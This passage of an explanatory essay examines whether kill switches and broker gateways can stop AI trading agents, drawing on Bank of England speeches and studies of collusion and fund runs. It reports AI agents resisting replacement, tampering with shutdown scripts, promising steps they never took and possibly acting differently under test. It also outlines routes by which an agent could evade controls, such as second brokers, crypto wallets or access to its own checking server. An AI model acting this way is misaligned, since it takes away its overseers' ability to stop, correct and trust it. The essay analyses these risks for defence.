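A few studies come close to testing the effect of competition. In SURVAIVAL, some agents read that nothing else could match them, and others read that the firm had already licensed a better successor. The second group blocked the outcome 5 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues' written dilemmas include the arrival of a superior competitor as one of five crises, but the competitor exists only in the text.

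*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Most models gave self-serving answers in both roles in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Describing the successor as a competitor strengthened the bias, and describing it as a continuation of the same system weakened it.

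This is the most direct evidence that rivalry matters, but it rests on one word in a prompt and a hypothetical recommendation. A model might also argue for whatever role it is given. The bias was strongest when the upgrade improved performance by less than 2 percentage points, and a sensible manager might also hesitate to upgrade for so small a gain.

The bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues did have real rivals but, like the selection experiments, no order to stop.

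Competition with other agents could encourage more rule-breaking than a threat of removal alone. Suppose a firm runs ten trading agents and keeps every agent that earns at least $1,000 a day. If all ten can reach that target honestly, none has to cheat to stay. Now suppose the firm instead drops the agent with the lowest profit each month. One agent must go, however well it trades, and an honest agent is more likely to be last if a rival inflates its reported profits. Ranking therefore guarantees that some agent has no honest way to stay, and in the office tasks, rule-breaking increased most when the honest route was blocked.

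## Can kill switches built for trading algorithms stop AI trading agents?

The ten trading agents in that example are hypothetical, and few firms seem to have anything like them yet. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research, according to *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech by Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. She cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, and warned that how firms use autonomous AI could change quickly.

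*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) summarises research that the Bank and the FCA published in October on how financial firms use AI agents. About 80% of respondents to the full survey had agents that supported decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These groups overlap because one firm can run several agents. The survey covers financial services in general, so a broadly autonomous agent may have nothing to do with trading.

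The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the whole financial system, concluded in November that agents still had a limited role in the functions the system depends on most.

### From fitted lines to language models

Machine-learning algorithms are much more common in trading than AI agents. They account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin from the European Central Bank.

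That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because machine learning includes simple statistical methods. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the FPC, cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade their own money. The firms used machine learning widely, but mostly linear and logistic regression, which fit simple formulas to past data such as recent price trends and the balance of the order book. Hall also understood that firms used more complex neural networks to find trading signals, then put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. A kill switch applies to such a program as it would to any other trading algorithm.

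A reinforcement learner chooses actions by trial and error. In a common version called Q-learning, the program keeps a score for each action in each situation and adjusts the score after every result. For example, a program might move the score a tenth of the way towards each new result. If its score for a large order is 700 and the order then loses 300, the score falls to 600. Anand and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as common in algorithmic trading, but most of the Dutch firms saw it as a promising method for the future.

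An LLM agent decides what to do by reasoning about whatever is in its prompt, and its tools may let it do much more than place orders.

### Extra profit without an agreement

Reinforcement learners can protect their profits in ways that nobody programmed. Hall describes a 2024 study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, which simulated a market where learning traders had private information. In some conditions the traders earned almost as much as a cartel would, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

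In a simplified example with invented numbers, two programs both have accurate information that a share is worth 24 cents more than its price. Every 1,000 shares that either one buys raises the price by a cent, and both pay the final price.

| Orders | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 6,000 | 12 cents | $720 each |
| One buys 9,000, the other 6,000 | 15 cents | $810 and $540 |
| Both buy 8,000 | 16 cents | $640 each |

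In a single round, each program does best to buy 8,000 if the other does. But they trade against each other every day. Suppose each buys 6,000 as long as the price rises by no more than 12 cents, and switches to 8,000 for two rounds if it rises further. A program that buys 9,000 gains $90 in that round but loses $80 in each of the next two. The restraint lasts because cheating loses more money than it gains, and the other program can detect it from the price. Dou and colleagues found that their programs learned price-triggered strategies of this kind when markets had little noise (few random price movements).

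If other people's orders moved the price by ten cents in either direction, a three-cent surprise would reveal very little. In noisy markets, the programs instead reached high profits by learning to trade too cautiously. The way Q-learning scores orders may explain how. Random price moves cause bigger gains and losses on large orders than on small ones, so a large order is more likely to lose heavily early on. Once its score drops below the small order's, the program rarely tries it again, so the score stays low even though the loss was bad luck. If both programs make this mistake, each benefits from the other's caution.

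Hall reports that this behaviour made prices less informative and markets less liquid. In the example, the price reflects 12 cents of the good news when both programs hold back and 16 cents when they compete.

None of this protects the running program from being switched off. If one firm switched its program off, the other firm's program could buy 12,000 shares and double its profit to $1,440, so preventing the shutdown would not benefit it. The switched-off program has a score for each order size, but none of its actions can affect the switch. The firm can reload those scores from a file the next day.

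A trading program that learns by trial and error can come to avoid being stopped, in a limited sense. If a $2,000 loss ends its trading for the day, it may learn to trade more carefully as its losses approach $2,000, which its owner will probably welcome. But if the program can also influence how its losses are calculated, it might learn to make them look smaller, so the firm should calculate them in separate software.

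### When AI investors withdraw their money

Agents can also protect their owners' capital by withdrawing it from an investment. Anand and colleagues compared how Q-learning programs and large language models make this decision in simulations.

In a hypothetical fund, ten investors each have $10, and anyone who leaves now gets the full $10. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets quickly, for 80 cents on the dollar. The remaining assets grow by 10% and go to those who stayed. If nobody leaves, each investor gets $11. If two leave, the fund sells $25 of assets, and the other eight get about $10.31 each. If three leave, the other seven get only about $9.82 each. An investor who expects three others to leave should therefore leave too, even if nothing is wrong with the fund.

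Anand and colleagues found that the Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to runs. The language models were less prone to runs, but they differed from each other and were hard to predict. These differences create different problems for whoever has to intervene, so a single rule for all "AI investors" might suit neither type.

A kill switch helps little in a run on a fund. Switching off an investor's agent leaves the investor's money in the fund, so the investor bears a loss the agent was trying to avoid. A fund that suspends withdrawals does the same to all its investors.

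### What worries the Bank of England

In 2024 Hall imagined two future trading programs built on neural networks: Val, which trades when a price seems wrong, and Flo, which predicts other traders' orders. He worries that Val's success could make the market uniform, because capital moves to whatever performs best, as it did when programs took over the race to react to economic news. Hall took part in that race as a young trader and thinks no sensible human would try it now. He admits that programs like Val could be as varied as human traders, but he suspects that firms will settle on one best design and stop paying for alternatives.

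Flo might learn that it makes the most money in turmoil and start to make shocks worse, while looking harmless on ordinary days. Hall wants firms to train such programs to follow market rules, and to test whether they still comply when they could break the rules without being caught. He also thinks every such program needs stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch, and that its manager should be responsible for what it does.

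Hall was describing possible dangers. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By the following spring the Bank sounded more urgent, saying in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and that the FPC had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

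As part of its response, the Bank runs Project Logos with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the project, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The three institutions want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders buy or sell the same things at once.

Breeden suggested also using such simulations to test remedies. One is to build public goals into agents' objectives. Another is a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She was particularly concerned that agents' objectives might drift from the original ones, and doubted that a person could realistically check every action.

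Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a Bank of England speech, "Principals and Agents". He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank noted in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups.

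The FPC also pointed out that agents could destabilise markets even if each did what its owner intended. The crash of May 2010 is a good precedent, since the programs that withdrew from the market were working as designed.

A firm's kill switch was built to stop a single malfunctioning program, which is a different problem from stopping AI trading agents. It relies on the program's orders passing through a gateway that someone else controls, on somebody recognising the fault in time, and on the market being able to function without the program.

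### Can an agent get around the gateway?

However an agent reaches a decision, the order it sends to an exchange is the same kind of message that Knight's router sent. A broker's server can reject the order without understanding the reasoning behind it, and an agent can't get past a credit limit by arguing persuasively. This is the best reason to think existing controls will work on AI agents, and it's a very good one when a single agent trades through a single broker.

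A kill switch does depend on keeping the agent away from the controls. An agent that maintains its firm's software might be able to log in to the server that checks its orders, and some LLM agents in shutdown experiments tampered with scripts they could reach. A firm can guard against this by running the checks on a machine where the agent has no account, much as US brokers must keep exclusive control of the checks on their customers' orders.

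An agent with other tools could still trade by emailing a second broker, asking a colleague to place an order, or using a crypto wallet on a blockchain exchange that nobody can halt. To stop it completely, the firm has to revoke its passwords, payment rights and wallet keys as well as block its orders. Staff can do this quickly only if they already have a list of what the agent can use.

The gateway is much less useful when many firms' agents share a fault. Suppose 400 firms use agents built on the same model, and each firm has a limit of $10 million. A misleading news report makes each firm's agents sell $5 million of the same shares. Together the firms sell $2 billion, yet each uses only half its limit.

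An exchange could see the total but might not know that the orders had a common source. Order identifiers typically identify a firm, a trader or an algorithm, and two different algorithms can rely on the same model. According to Business Quarter, financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. To shut off one faulty model across the market, the authorities would also need to know which model was behind each order, and without that information they would have to stop everyone from trading.

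The model's supplier could stop agents at all 400 firms from making new decisions by cutting off access to the model. But the agents' existing orders would stay in the market, and the firms could no longer use the model for anything else. If the firms had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, its developer could not cut off their access.

### Would anyone notice the fault in time?

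Supervisors may have more time to stop an LLM agent than to stop a high-frequency program, because the agent can take seconds to reason through a decision. They lose that extra time if the agent writes or starts a fast trading program, as a human trader would.

The harder problem is telling bad decisions from good ones. Anyone who compared the orders Knight's router sent with the orders its customers had placed could see that the router was wrong. Hall notes that when a neural network suddenly switches from buying to selling, a person would find it extremely hard to tell whether the model has made a mistake or is responding to something important in the prices. A manager who stops the model every time this happens loses the trades the firm bought it to make.

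Asking an LLM agent to explain itself may help, but the answer could be false. In the SURVAIVAL tests, agents that protected themselves often promised steps they never took. Supervisors need to check an agent's explanation of its trading against the broker's records.

Collusion would be even harder to catch, because existing alarms are triggered by too much trading. The two programs that restrain each other buy 12,000 shares instead of 16,000, so they stay further below every limit on order size or position. Suppose a supervisor somehow knows that each program would earn $640 a round under competition, and that luck makes profits vary with a standard deviation of $2,000. Detecting the extra $80 from collusion, at a significance of two standard deviations, would take (2 × 2,000/80)² = 2,500 rounds. A fast program might trade that many times in a morning, but a portfolio manager who trades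 once a day would need about ten years.

A switch that reacts to sudden changes is also likely to miss a gradual drift in an agent's objective. If an agent takes 1% more risk each week than the week before, it takes about two-thirds more after a year, though no single week's change is large. A fixed limit on risk would eventually stop the drift. The firm could find it sooner by giving the current agent and last year's version the same market data and comparing their orders, provided the agent doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

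### Can the market do without the agent?

The gateway can block any program, however it reasons. But the economist Jon Danielsson argues that a widely used AI system may be too important to turn off because of what would happen afterward.

In the earlier example of ten market-making programs, suppose six rely on the same faulty model and a regulator blocks them all. The other four then have to absorb all the selling and face a 7.5% fall, which exceeds all of their pause limits, so they withdraw too. If the regulator leaves the six running, customers keep trading at prices from a faulty model. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to use even a switch that works perfectly.

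A market could become this dependent without any agent trying to become indispensable. If capital keeps moving to the most profitable system, as Hall expects, that system's competitors shrink or close, and the people who used to do its job leave. The system then becomes harder to stop because there is less to replace it. It would resemble the entangled agents Hendrycks describes, except that a whole market would depend on it.

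Danielsson's argument applies more to a possible future market than to the present one. Turning agents off would be only an inconvenience as long as they mostly do research and have a limited role in essential functions. Even in a market that depended on agents, a regulator could halt all trading for 15 minutes so that the remaining firms didn't have to buy alone, but somebody would still have to supply liquidity when trading resumed.

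Firms could keep a simpler program ready for that purpose and run it on a small share of their trading to check that it works. Competition discourages this, because the backup earns less than the main system and much of the benefit goes to other people. The same externality led brokers to offer naked access. The FPC wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority, and a backup is cheapest to maintain while firms still have the staff and software that the agents would replace.
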